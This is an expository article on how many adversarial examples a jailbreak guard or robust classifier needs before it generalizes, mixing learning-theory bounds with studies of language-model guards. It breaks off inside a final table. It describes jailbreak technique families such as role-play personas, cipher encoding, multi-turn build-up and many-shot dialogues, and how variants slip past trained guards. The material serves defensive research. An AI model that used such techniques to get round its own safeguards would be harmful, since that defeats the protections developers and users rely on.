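# How many adversarial examples a safety defence needs before it generalizes to unseen attacks

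## What counts as an example and what counts as an unseen attack

An adversarial example is an input deliberately made or altered to cause a machine-learning model to make a mistake. Researchers first studied adversarial examples in spam filters and malware detectors, then in image classifiers, and now also in language models, where they are called jailbreaks. Developers usually build a defence by collecting past attacks and fitting the defence to them. The defence is useful only if it also stops attacks outside the collection, so developers have to decide how many examples to gather. The number they need depends on what counts as one example and how much new attacks differ from those collected.

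### Adversarial examples in images

The term "adversarial example" dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a change too small to see can switch an image classifier's answer, and that the same altered image often fools other networks too. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a mechanism. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every pixel by a small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. These shifts add up. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the score moves by ε × m × n, which grows with the size of the image. In the paper's test on a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, setting ε to a quarter of the range between black and white raised the error rate from 1.6% to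 99%.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved under fairly mild assumptions that small adversarial changes to the input can fool convolutional networks (a standard design for images) even when their weights are random. Poor training therefore does not fully explain this weakness.

To measure resistance, a researcher first has to fix what the attacker may do. The perturbation set B(x) contains all the altered versions of an input x that the attacker may use. For images it is usually every picture whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε. Ordinary error is the probability that a classifier f gives an input the wrong label. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define robust error, for an input x with true label y, as

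P[ some x′ in B(x) has f(x′) ≠ y ]

An input counts as an error if even one version in the whole set is harmful. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists the accuracy of four classifiers trained to resist such changes. The best was right on 79.7% of unaltered photographs and on 62.3% under a standard battery of attacks. Its ordinary error was therefore 20.3%, and its robust error was at least 37.7%, since the battery may have missed an altered version that works. Robust accuracy has improved slowly. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues gave the best published figure on CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small images, as 47%. The most robust model catalogued in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reaches 75.28%.

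### Jailbreaks and the two kinds of defence

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. It can count as an adversarial example even though a reader can usually see that something is odd about it, unlike the invisible changes made to images. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the definition rests on the attacker's aim of causing a mistake, and that a change need not be imperceptible to qualify. Language lacks a tidy perturbation set because nobody can list every way of rewording a request. Studies of jailbreaks therefore rarely report a robust error, and instead try a sample of attacks and report how many worked.

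The number of attacks that succeed varies a great deal between models. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test that estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, but an attacker could break Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

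Developers defend language models mainly with refusal training, which adjusts a model's weights so that it declines harmful requests, and with guards, which are separate classifiers that screen the model's inputs or outputs. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard in daily use at the security company Sangfor and explains why firms like this arrangement. Retraining the main model is expensive, and if refusals are the only defence, an attacker who gets past them meets no second barrier. A guard can be a small model that engineers update separately. Large developers use both methods. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists model alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring as parts of one layered defence.

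### Success rates and false alarms

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful answer. When a guard is present, an attempt must get past both the guard and the model's own refusals, so *SelfGrader* (2026) separately reports the share of attacks that pass the guard. The guard's detection rate is the share of attacks it stops, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it blocks.

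A detection rate means little on its own. Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages a day, 100 of which are attacks. The three guards below are hypothetical.

| Guard | Detection rate | False positive rate | Attacks blocked | Harmless messages blocked | Attacks as a share of all blocked messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 10% | 99 | 9,990 | 1% |
| B | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
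| C (blocks everything) | 100% | 100% | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |

Guard C detects every attack but is useless. Guard A stops nine more attacks a day than guard B, but it also turns away nearly 9,900 more harmless users. Most guards produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which a message is blocked. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate, so two guards are comparable only at the same false positive rate. When Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) retrained a guard on new attacks in *Rapid Response*, they set its threshold so that the system refused no more often than before. The same reasoning applies to refusal training. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on answering harmless requests as well as on refusing harmful ones.

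Attack success rates are hard to compare when studies differ in how many tries an attack gets or in how accurately harmful answers are identified. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a study that reported 89% success for one attack and 31% for another. The first attack counted as successful if any of 392 responses to a request succeeded, while the second was scored on a single response. If a request succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, so the gap may be due more to the number of tries than to the attack. In a worked example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, but a judge that is 80% accurate on each puts them at 60% and 46%, because it overcounts harmful answers from one and undercounts them from the other.

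### Four degrees of novelty

"Unseen" can mean several things, which a harmless game can help separate. An operator tells an assistant never to reveal a hidden word, and users try to make it do so. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) gave 48 participants from a master's course this game, among other tasks. They also sorted jailbreaks into seven attack categories, each a group of techniques that work by a similar mechanism. A technique is one recognisable way of disguising or framing a request.

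Suppose a guard has trained on one sort of attempt only, in which the user asks the assistant to play a forgetful butler who lets the word slip. The next attempt could differ from it in four degrees:

1. A new request under a known technique. The butler returns, but the user now wants a locker number that the assistant must also protect.
2. A variant, meaning a modified form of a known technique. The butler becomes a parrot on a pirate ship.
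3. A new technique in a known attack category. The user drops the persona and asks for a short story in which the word happens to appear. Giarrusso and colleagues place role-play and fictional framing in the same category.
4. A new attack category. There is no fiction at all, and the user writes the question in a simple code.

Peng and colleagues tested the first two degrees separately. Their "in-distribution" test kept six known techniques but changed the harmful requests, and their "out-of-distribution" test used a variant of each technique. Neither test involved a technique entirely new to the guard.

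The boundaries between attack techniques depend on the taxonomy. One of those six techniques hides the request in a cipher, and its variant replaces the ciphers seen in training with Morse code, which another researcher might call a new technique. Another technique builds up the attack over several turns, and its variant also encodes every message, which adds a second attack category under Giarrusso and colleagues' scheme. Real attackers also combine techniques. Most of the 1,364 conversations in the Italian dataset built from the students' attempts carry more than one label.

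Difficulty does not have to follow the order of the list, either. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) presents a defence that rescales selected components inside a language model. When trained on plain harmful requests without jailbreaks, it rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, against 96.58% when the training data also included two families of jailbreak. By contrast, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that one guard scored 91.0% on public test prompts and 33.8% on 145 prompts that the researchers wrote. "Novel" in that study could mean any of the four degrees. The study also notes that the public prompts may have leaked into the guard's training data, in which case the higher score would not show how the guard handles unseen prompts.

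### What "how many examples" can count

The guard that Peng and colleagues retrained is known for needing one example, but that figure counts only observed attacks per technique. The training set covered six techniques, so it held six observed attacks, plus roughly 6,000 variants because a language model wrote 1,000 imitations for each technique. Ming and colleagues start from at least 30 observed examples of a new technique and expand them into about 4,000 samples, half of them harmless. The first project's "one" and the second's "4,000" are not comparable, because the first counts observed attacks and the second counts samples after expansion.

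We can also count distinct techniques or attack categories, and these counts grow much more slowly than the number of prompts. A thousand role-play prompts that differ only in the character, such as a butler or a parrot, still use one technique. Two of the six techniques in the *Rapid Response* study are gradual build-up over several turns and the use of many sample dialogues in which the model complies. Both fit the category that Giarrusso and colleagues label data poisoning, so the six techniques cover fewer than six categories. (The study's introduction refers to one example from each attack "category" but means each technique.) For a developer worried about new categories, the number of categories in the training data may matter far more than the number of prompts.

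A service can suffer many more successful attacks before its defence holds than the number of examples it collects. Peng and colleagues assume that each observed example is a jailbreak that worked and that somebody noticed afterwards. If monitoring catches a share q of successful attacks, a service suffers m/q of them on average while collecting m examples. If it catches one in twenty, each example corresponds to about twenty harmful answers, plus any given while engineers retrain the guard. Examples can also be collected with less harm. Sangfor's staff gather new techniques from customers' reports, internal exercises, preprints and security forums, and an attack found in a preprint need not have harmed anyone.

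Learning theory uses another count, sample complexity, which is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a stated error with a stated probability. Schmidt and colleagues proved that it can be much larger for robust error than for ordinary error. However, the examples in their theorem are ordinary labelled inputs, and the attacker appears only at test time, so their result does not give the number of jailbreaks to collect.

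A usable estimate of how many examples a defence needs must specify what counts as one example, how novel the unseen attacks are, and what attack success and false positive rates the developer will accept.

### Attack categories and harm categories

Every jailbreak combines something the attacker wants with a way of asking for it. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, call these the goal and the framing, and they built a set of prompts that keeps one fixed while the other varies. The harm category is the subject of the request, such as fraud or weapons, regardless of the attack technique. Asking a fictional character about fraud and asking one about weapons fall into the same attack category but different harm categories. Ming and colleagues found both new techniques and new harms in live traffic. Of six new threats that their guard had to learn, three disguised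 familiar harms in unfamiliar ways, and three were unfamiliar harms, including gambling, in ordinary wording.

A researcher can hold out either harm categories or families of attack, and in both cases might report that a defence "generalizes to unseen categories". *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) fitted a defence for a model that reads images, using 50 jailbreak and 50 refusal samples from a single harm category, and tested it on four others from the same dataset. The five categories were animal harm, financial harm, privacy violations, self-harm and violence. Average attack success rates came within 1.8 percentage points of those for the study's main version of the defence. This is good evidence that a defence fitted on one subject can work on another, but it gives little reason to expect protection against a new disguise, which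 *AttentionSwitch* tested by leaving out families of attack. The two kinds of test are easy to confuse, partly because, as Giarrusso and colleagues observe, many deployed guards sort prompts by risk and have no labels for technique.

Harm categories still affect the results. In testing at the UK AI Security Institute, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours to find, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content (Davies, 2025, *State of Jailbreaks*). If the held-out attacks ask mostly about biology, a low success rate may be due to the subject rather than to the defence generalizing to a new technique. A fair test uses the same mix of harm categories in the training data and the held-out attacks. Ming and colleagues apply a similar rule to their training data by requiring each batch for a new technique to cover all ten of their harm categories.

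## Why robust learning can need more data than ordinary learning

The theory of robust learning starts with an attack simpler than a jailbreak, in which the attacker can change each number in an input by at most ε. The classifier is trained on ordinary labelled inputs, and the attacker acts only after training. Even so, a classifier can need far more training examples to withstand this attack than to classify unaltered inputs well.

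### The two-Gaussian model

Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust learning can need more data than ordinary learning, using a very simple model of data. Each input x is a list of d numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1. Positive inputs have the average θ and negative inputs have the average −θ. Each number also has independent Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with standard deviation σ, so the data form two round clouds centred on θ and −θ.

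The entries of θ have a typical size of 1, while the noise level σ can grow in proportion to d^(1/4), where d is the number of pixels. With many pixels, the noise in each can be several times stronger than the signal, so a classifier has to add up weak evidence from all of them.

The learner does not know θ. A natural method is to multiply each training example by its label, so that they all point roughly towards θ, and then average the results. The average, w, gives the weights of a linear classifier, which outputs +1 if the weighted sum w·x is positive.

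This method needs only one training example to reach an ordinary error of at most 1% with high probability, provided σ is below a fixed multiple of d^(1/4). Schmidt and colleagues proved that 64ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of at most 1% when ε is between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼. Against a weaker attacker, with ε below this range, one example is enough for the same robust error.

The lower bound applies to every learning method, not only those that produce linear classifiers. If the number of examples is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, where d is the number of pixels, the expected robust error is almost one half or worse. A classifier that always answers +1 also has a robust error of one half, so training on so few examples gives no protection. The upper and lower bounds differ only by a constant factor and a factor of log d. The number of examples needed for robust accuracy therefore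 grows roughly with √d, while ordinary accuracy needs only one example regardless of d.

### A worked example

For a linear classifier, both kinds of error have exact formulas. Let Q(z) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z, ‖w‖ the length of the weight vector, and ‖w‖₁ the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Then

ordinary error = Q( w·θ / (σ‖w‖) )

robust error = Q( (w·θ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖) )

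Positive inputs score w·θ on average, and noise gives their scores a standard deviation of σ‖w‖. The attack on linear classifiers that Goodfellow and colleagues described can lower each score by ε‖w‖₁.

The table gives the results for a typical draw of the training examples when d = 10,000, every entry of θ is 1, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5. After one training example, each weight is 1 plus noise with standard deviation 5. Averaging over n examples reduces that standard deviation to 5/√n.

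| Training examples | Noise in each weight | Average score of a positive input | Largest shift the attacker can cause | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 10,000 | 20,300 | 0.004% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 10,000 | 14,700 | below 0.001% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 10,000 | 9,800 | below 0.001% | 43% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 10,000 | 7,500 | below 0.001% | 0.4% |

The noise in the weights does little harm on unaltered inputs, because errors in thousands of weights largely cancel when the classifier adds them up. An attacker can prevent this cancellation by choosing the direction in which to push each pixel, so every weight adds its absolute value to the attacker's total, even if it is mostly noise. Extra training examples shrink these useless weights. With unlimited data, w would equal θ, the attacker's largest shift would fall to 5,000, and the robust error would be practically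 zero. A robust classifier therefore exists in this example, and the difficulty is learning it.

The robust error for five examples is the least stable figure in the table because the attacker's shift almost equals the average score. It would fall between 37% and 50% in about two thirds of draws.

The gap widens with the size of the input. Let d = 10⁸, about the number of values in a 33-megapixel colour photograph, and σ = 50. One example still gives an ordinary error of about 0.003%, but it now takes 476 examples to bring the robust error below one half, compared with five before. The change is also abrupt: the robust error is about 97% with 450 examples and about 5% with 500. The number of pixels has grown 10,000-fold and the number of examples about a hundredfold, as the square-root rule predicts. (The example has more noise and a stronger attacker than the upper bound allows for, so its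 figures come directly from the two error formulas.)

### Why no learning method avoids the gap

A method other than averaging might need fewer examples. To rule this out, Schmidt and colleagues asked how much any method can learn about θ from n examples.

Suppose each entry of θ is drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. The best estimate of θ, which we call m, is then the average of the label-corrected examples, shrunk towards zero by the factor n/(σ² + n). Given these examples, a new positive input follows a spherical Gaussian distribution centred on m, and a new negative input follows one of equal width centred on −m.

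If no entry of m is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract m from every positive input and add m to every negative one. The two clouds then coincide, centred on zero. A classifier that labels a share p of this combined cloud +1 is wrong on the altered positive inputs with probability 1 − p and on the altered negative inputs with probability p, so its average error is one half whatever the value of p.

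The shift in effect cancels what the learner has found out about the difference between the classes, but the attacker can use it only if no entry of m is larger than ε. With few examples, a typical entry has size √n/σ, and the largest of the d entries is roughly √(2 log d) times as big. The attack therefore works as long as n is below about ε²σ²/(2 log d). The published theorem uses the more cautious constant 8 instead of 2, and setting σ² proportional to √d gives the bound stated above.

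This attacker needs only the training data and does not have to inspect the classifier. The same two shifts work against every model trained on that data, which may help explain why an altered image that fools one network often fools others.

The theorem is much better at describing how the data requirement grows than at estimating how many examples are needed. With d = 10⁸, σ = 50 and ε = 0.5, the published lower bound rules out only training sets of four or fewer examples, although averaging needed 476 in the example above. The bound also averages over many possible values of θ, so a method with good prior knowledge of θ could need less data. For this reason, Schmidt and colleagues suggest that building more prior knowledge into image classifiers might help.

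### A case in which the gap disappears

The size of the gap depends on the data. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, the Bernoulli model, every pixel is either +1 or −1. The two classes have opposite fixed patterns, and each pixel of an input matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ.

With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, each pixel agrees 60% of the time, and one training example again gives an ordinary error of about 0.003%. If an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.5, a pixel that was +1 ends up between 0.5 and 1.5, so its sign stays the same. The classifier can therefore recover the original input exactly by first replacing every positive value with +1 and every negative value with −1. This thresholding step makes the robust error equal to the ordinary error, so one example is enough for both.

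A linear classifier without the thresholding step fails here however much data it has. Even one built from the exact pattern has an average score of 2,000 on a positive input, and the attacker can shift the score by 5,000. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, against attackers weak enough for a linear classifier to resist, the number of examples such a classifier needs again grows roughly as √d. A developer who knows what the attacker can change may therefore gain more by undoing the change than by collecting data.

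### The image experiments of 2018

Schmidt and colleagues then looked for the same gap in three collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (photographs of everyday objects and animals) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They used adversarial training, in which a program searches at every step for the allowed change to each image that most increases the model's loss, then adjusts the model to classify the changed image correctly. They repeated this on training sets of increasing size, each containing the previous one.

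On all three datasets, reaching a given level of robust accuracy took many more training images than reaching the same level of ordinary accuracy. The difference was clearest on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images and where ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

On CIFAR-10 test images, the model reached 87% ordinary accuracy but only 47% robust accuracy. It had enough capacity to fit the training images almost perfectly even under attack, but this robustness did not generalize. On MNIST, robust accuracy was about 90%, with little difference between training and test images. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, much like the Bernoulli model, and a fixed thresholding layer reduced the number of training images needed for robustness. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values.

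### How large the gap can become

In 2018 it was still unknown whether the gap could be larger than √d. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) constructed a case where the gap is exponential in d.

In one construction, each input has d − 1 entries that are randomly +1 or −1, and a last entry that is very small. The label is an arbitrary function of the large entries, equivalent to a lookup table with 2^(d−1) rows. The sign of the small entry also gives the label, so an ordinary classifier can always be right by using that sign alone. But an attacker can set the small entry to zero, and then a classifier needs the lookup table. It can learn at most n rows of that table from n examples.

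For example, suppose each input has 27 entries and the training set has a million examples. The table has about 67 million rows, so the examples cover at most 1.5% of it, and any learning method has an average robust error of at least 49%. Yet a perfect robust classifier exists, because small changes do not alter the signs of the large entries.

This construction is artificial, but Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the problem in CIFAR-10. They split the images into 3,072 directions, ordered by how much the images vary along each one. Removing the first 512 left only about 2% of the variation, but an ordinary network trained on that remainder still reached about 85% accuracy. A small alteration can overwrite such faint signals, so a robust classifier cannot rely on them. When they kept only the 16 strongest directions and the faint ones after the first 512, ordinary accuracy was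 86% and robust accuracy was 35%.

They also found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified robust accuracy by about five percentage points. Certified robust accuracy is the share of images for which a proof guarantees that no allowed alteration changes the correct answer. At that rate, a gain of 20 points takes sixteen times as much data, and more once each doubling starts to add less. Extra computation on the same data helped much less. They limit the total size of the alteration rather than the change to each pixel, so their percentages are not comparable with those of Schmidt and colleagues.

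### Guarantees for any data

The results so far concern particular kinds of data. Learning theorists also ask what a learner can guarantee for any data, if it knows only the class of classifiers it will be compared against. The answer depends on how flexible the class is, which they measure by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points + or −, some classifier in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Classifiers that divide a plane by a straight line can shatter some sets of three points but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3.

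In ordinary learning, a class of classifiers is learnable from a finite number of examples exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, and the learner can choose the classifier in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set.

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) showed that choosing a classifier from the class can fail when there is an attacker. In the simplest form of the construction, all inputs have the true label +, and their perturbation sets do not overlap. Every classifier in the class labels all the unaltered inputs +, but for a third of them it has blind spots, which are altered versions that it labels −. For every possible choice of that third, the class contains a classifier with blind spots there, and no two classifiers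 share a blind spot. The VC dimension of this class is at most 1.

Now suppose that only two thirds of the inputs ever occur, and that the training set contains at most half of those. The learner can pick a classifier without blind spots around the training inputs. But the blind spots must then lie around other inputs, and the learner cannot tell from the training set which of these will occur. With probability at least 1/7, the chosen classifier has a robust error above 1/8. Montasser and colleagues combined ever larger versions of this construction to obtain a class in which no finite number of examples is enough for a learner that must choose from the class.

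A learner that may go outside the class can take a majority vote among any three of these classifiers. The vote is right on every altered input because each blind spot belongs to only one classifier. Montasser and colleagues proved that a more elaborate vote works in general, so every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable for any perturbation set. Their method finds classifiers that are right on all altered versions of small groups of training examples, then combines them by boosting, which gives more weight to cases that earlier classifiers got wrong. The method requires the learner to know the perturbation set, which developers facing jailbreaks do not know.

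The number of examples in this guarantee grows with the VC dimension multiplied by the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped. For a class of VC dimension v, the dual can be almost 2^(v+1). If v is 10, ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to 10, while the robust bound can be proportional to about 20,000. The dual VC dimension is much smaller for many familiar classes, including linear classifiers. The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, so fewer may be enough. In 2019 Montasser and colleagues left open whether the number could grow in proportion to the VC dimension instead of exponentially.

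The bound on the number of training examples needed is smaller when the attacker has at most k altered versions of each input. This bound grows with the logarithm of k, which only doubles when k rises from a thousand to a million.

*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers, describes a proof that for linear classifiers and common kinds of small alteration, the VC dimension is the same with and without an attacker. The general upper bound on the number of examples is then the same too. This does not contradict the two-Gaussian theorem, because the bound has to cover the hardest possible data. For linear classifiers in 10,000 dimensions, it is on the order of 10,000 examples. The two Gaussian clouds are so easy to separate that one example was enough for ordinary accuracy and ten for robust accuracy, a difference too small for the bound to show.

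### Unlabelled and generated images

Images are usually cheaper to collect than to label. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in the two-Gaussian model the additional examples do not need labels. In their method, robust self-training, a developer trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples, uses it to label the rest, and then trains a robust classifier on all the examples.

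The method works because ordinary accuracy requires so little data. In the worked example with 10,000 pixels, a classifier trained on one labelled example mislabels only about one unaltered input in 23,000. It would almost certainly label nine more examples correctly. A classifier trained on all ten would then have a robust error of about 0.4%, even though a person labelled only one of them.

Carmon and colleagues also tested the method on real images by adding 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled ones in CIFAR-10. The model reached 62.5% robust accuracy, compared with 55.4% for an earlier model with a similar training objective but no additional images. The extra images did not help against attacks without robust training. When the team used them for ordinary self-training, without the robust final step, accuracy was 96.4% on unaltered images and 0% under attack.

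On SVHN, 531,000 additional images raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, and removing their labels reduced that gain by at most one point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that on CIFAR-10, unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled images gave. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reaches the same conclusion about unlabelled data for a Gaussian model.

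The unlabelled data should resemble the data the classifier will be used on. Carmon and colleagues proved that if only a share α of the unlabelled examples is relevant, self-training in the Gaussian model needs 1/α² times as many in total, or a hundred times as many if one in ten is relevant. Loosely related images can still help in practice. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020), easily gathered images from outside the dataset substantially raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

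Developers can also generate training images. Xiong and colleagues describe experiments in which images from a generative model significantly raised robust accuracy without any more real images. These are new ordinary images, unlike the generated variants of jailbreaks, which imitate attacks.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far this approach can go by training networks on generated CIFAR-10 images of varying quality. They used each image only once, to measure the value of each new image. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), summarising their results, reports that robust accuracy rises with model and dataset size but levels off near 90%. One reason is that some alterations within the allowed limit change an image so much that people misclassify it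 too. Better generated images also make training more efficient. Prach and Lampert add that, on these estimates, matching human performance on CIFAR-10 with the techniques of 2024 would take much more computation than training the large language models of that time.

The best model in Bunzel's 2026 catalogue reaches 75.28%. That is still well short of 90%, even though the dataset contains only tiny pictures with ten labels and researchers have studied adversarial examples for more than a decade.

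### When more data does not help

Several theoretical results show that additional data can be unnecessary or even harmful. Xiong and colleagues describe a proof that, for linear classifiers, a dataset large enough for ordinary accuracy is also large enough for robust accuracy when the classes lie much further apart than the attacker can move an input.

At the other extreme, Prach and Lampert cite a result by Min, Chen and Karbasi (2021) on Gaussian data, in which the test loss of a robustly trained linear classifier can get worse as the training set grows, or get worse for a while and then improve. A developer who adds data and sees no improvement therefore cannot tell from the theory whether to continue. If the limit lies in the type of classifier, as it does for linear classifiers in the Bernoulli model, no amount of data will help.

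### What carries over to language models

All of these results assume that the learner knows how the attacker may alter an input, and most also assume that each alteration is small. Neither assumption holds for jailbreaks, because language has no known perturbation set and a user who turns a request into a story may change every word of it. Xiong and colleagues also warn that most studies in their survey experimented only on image datasets, so their findings may not hold in other domains. Some findings on scale already differ. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites research in which larger language models were not consistently more robust, although their ordinary accuracy improved with size.

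The mechanism could still apply to text. A guard trained on role-play jailbreaks might learn to recognise a stock phrase that most of them contain. It would then do very well on new prompts with that phrase but fail once attackers drop it, much as Prach and Lampert's classifier fails when an attacker erases the small entry. Testing the guard on more prompts of the same kind would not reveal the weakness. This is a reason to expect that a guard needs more data, or more varied data, to withstand deliberate changes than to recognise the kinds of attack in its training data.

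Thresholding has a counterpart in text. If attackers replace letters with similar-looking symbols, an operator can convert the symbols back before the message reaches the guard, which then needs no training examples of that alteration. This works only for alterations the operator knows about and can reverse.

The theorems do not give the number of jailbreaks to collect. The bound ε²√d depends on the size of the alteration, ε, and the number of pixels, d, and the noise level σ must also be known. Nobody has established what the corresponding quantities would be for a conversation in ordinary language.

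## Learning bounds when the set of attacks is unknown

The theorems above require a description of everything the attacker may do. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) drops this requirement. The learner gets information about the perturbation set only from attacks on its own classifiers. The number of attacks it needs depends on how flexible its class of classifiers is. The VC dimension measures flexibility for random examples, but here an attacker chooses the examples, so this setting needs a different measure.

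### The game of forced mistakes

The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force even the best learner to make in the following game. In each round, the opponent names an input, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent announces the correct label. The opponent may declare every prediction wrong, as long as at least one classifier in the class agrees with all the labels announced so far.

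Suppose a developer has 1,024 candidate detectors and knows that one of them is always right. The developer treats each message as the majority of the remaining candidates would. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates are wrong and drop out. The number left falls from 1,024 to at most 512, then 256, and after ten mistakes only the right detector remains. The developer therefore makes at most ten mistakes, regardless of how many messages arrive or how many ways attackers can alter them.

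Other classes allow unlimited mistakes. Suppose a guard gives each message a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and blocks everything above a cut-off, which the developer has to learn. This class has a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off blocks the lower of two scores and passes the higher. In the game, the opponent first names a score of 0.5. If the learner blocks it, the opponent declares the message harmless and next names 0.75. If the learner passes it, the opponent declares it an attack and next names 0.25. Each mistake halves the interval that can contain the cut-off, but the opponent can always name the new midpoint, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. Ordinary learning is easy here because random messages would almost never fall in so narrow an interval, which is about a millionth wide after 20 mistakes. Rounding the scores to 1,024 levels would bring the limit back to ten mistakes.

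### A perfect attack oracle

Montasser and colleagues considered three settings that differ in what the learner can find out about attacks. In the most favourable setting, the learner can consult a perfect attack oracle during training. It submits a classifier and a labelled example, and the oracle either returns an allowed alteration that fools the classifier or certifies that none exists.

The simplest method checks the current classifier on each training example in turn and updates it whenever the oracle returns an attack. It stops after a full pass with no attacks. Each returned attack counts as a mistake in the online learning game, so there are at most L of them for a class with Littlestone dimension L. With 1,000 training examples and L = 10, the method needs at most 11 passes, or 11,000 queries, at most 10 of which return an attack.

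The final classifier depends only on the training examples that led to an update, of which there are at most L. It also handles the remaining examples correctly, which is evidence that it will work on new inputs. To reach a robust error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, the method needs a constant times (L + log(1/δ))/ε examples. For L = 10 and ε = δ = 1%, that is about 1,500 times the constant. If no classifier in the class resists every attack, a variant guarantees a robust error of at most twice the best achievable, plus ε. The number of examples then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

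A more elaborate method needs fewer examples when L is large, because the number it needs depends only on the VC dimension v and the dual VC dimension v*, and is roughly v × v*². But the number of queries can grow as 2^(v²v*²) × L. If v and v* are both 3, the first factor is 2⁸¹, or about 2 × 10²⁴, even without the constants and logarithms in the exponent.

No method can avoid the Littlestone dimension entirely. Montasser and colleagues proved this by considering a learner that knows exactly how unaltered inputs are distributed, but not which of n perturbation sets, one per cut-off, the attacker uses. Finding out which set it is takes at least ½ log₂(n − 1) queries. That minimum is five for 1,024 cut-offs and grows without limit as n does. A class is robustly learnable in this setting exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. For a developer, this means that even unlimited ordinary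 data cannot always replace information about attacks.

Nobody has a perfect oracle for jailbreaks. A tester can show that an attack works, but cannot certify that every possible rewording fails.

### An imperfect attacker that does not change

Real attack programs sometimes miss an alteration that would have fooled the classifier. In the second setting, the learner trains against one fixed attack program, which may be imperfect in this way. The learner updates its classifier each time the program fools it, and releases the first classifier that the program fails to fool in a long enough run of attempts.

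With L = 10, at most 11 classifiers are tested. A classifier that fails on more than 1% of attempts has less than a 0.09% chance of surviving 700 in a row. If the developer releases a classifier only after it survives 700 consecutive attempts, the chance of releasing one that fails this often is therefore below 1%, and testing takes at most 7,700 attempts. In general, the numbers of examples and attempts both grow in proportion to L log(L/δ)/ε.

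This setting resembles testing a guard with an automated jailbreak program before release. But the guarantee applies only to that program, and a stronger program may succeed far more often.

### A live attacker

In the third setting, the learner keeps updating after release. An adaptive attacker knows the current classifier and chooses each alteration accordingly. Whenever an attack succeeds, the learner receives the altered input and its correct label. Each success again counts as a mistake in the game, so at most L attacks in total can succeed against a suitable learner.

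It is less clear how many successes an attacker can force. For n cut-offs, the attacker can force about half of L, so the limit is nearly the best possible. For an arbitrary class, the proven minimum grows only as log log L. Under the general results, if L is 1,024, an attacker can force at least two successes and at most 1,024. In 2021, Montasser and colleagues described this as a possible exponential gap and left it open. They also did not know whether more unaltered examples would reduce the number of successful attacks for some classes.

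The three settings give very different protection if the attacker changes after training:

| Setting | New attack method, same perturbation set | Alterations outside the original perturbation set |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect attack oracle | Robust error stays at most ε | No guarantee |
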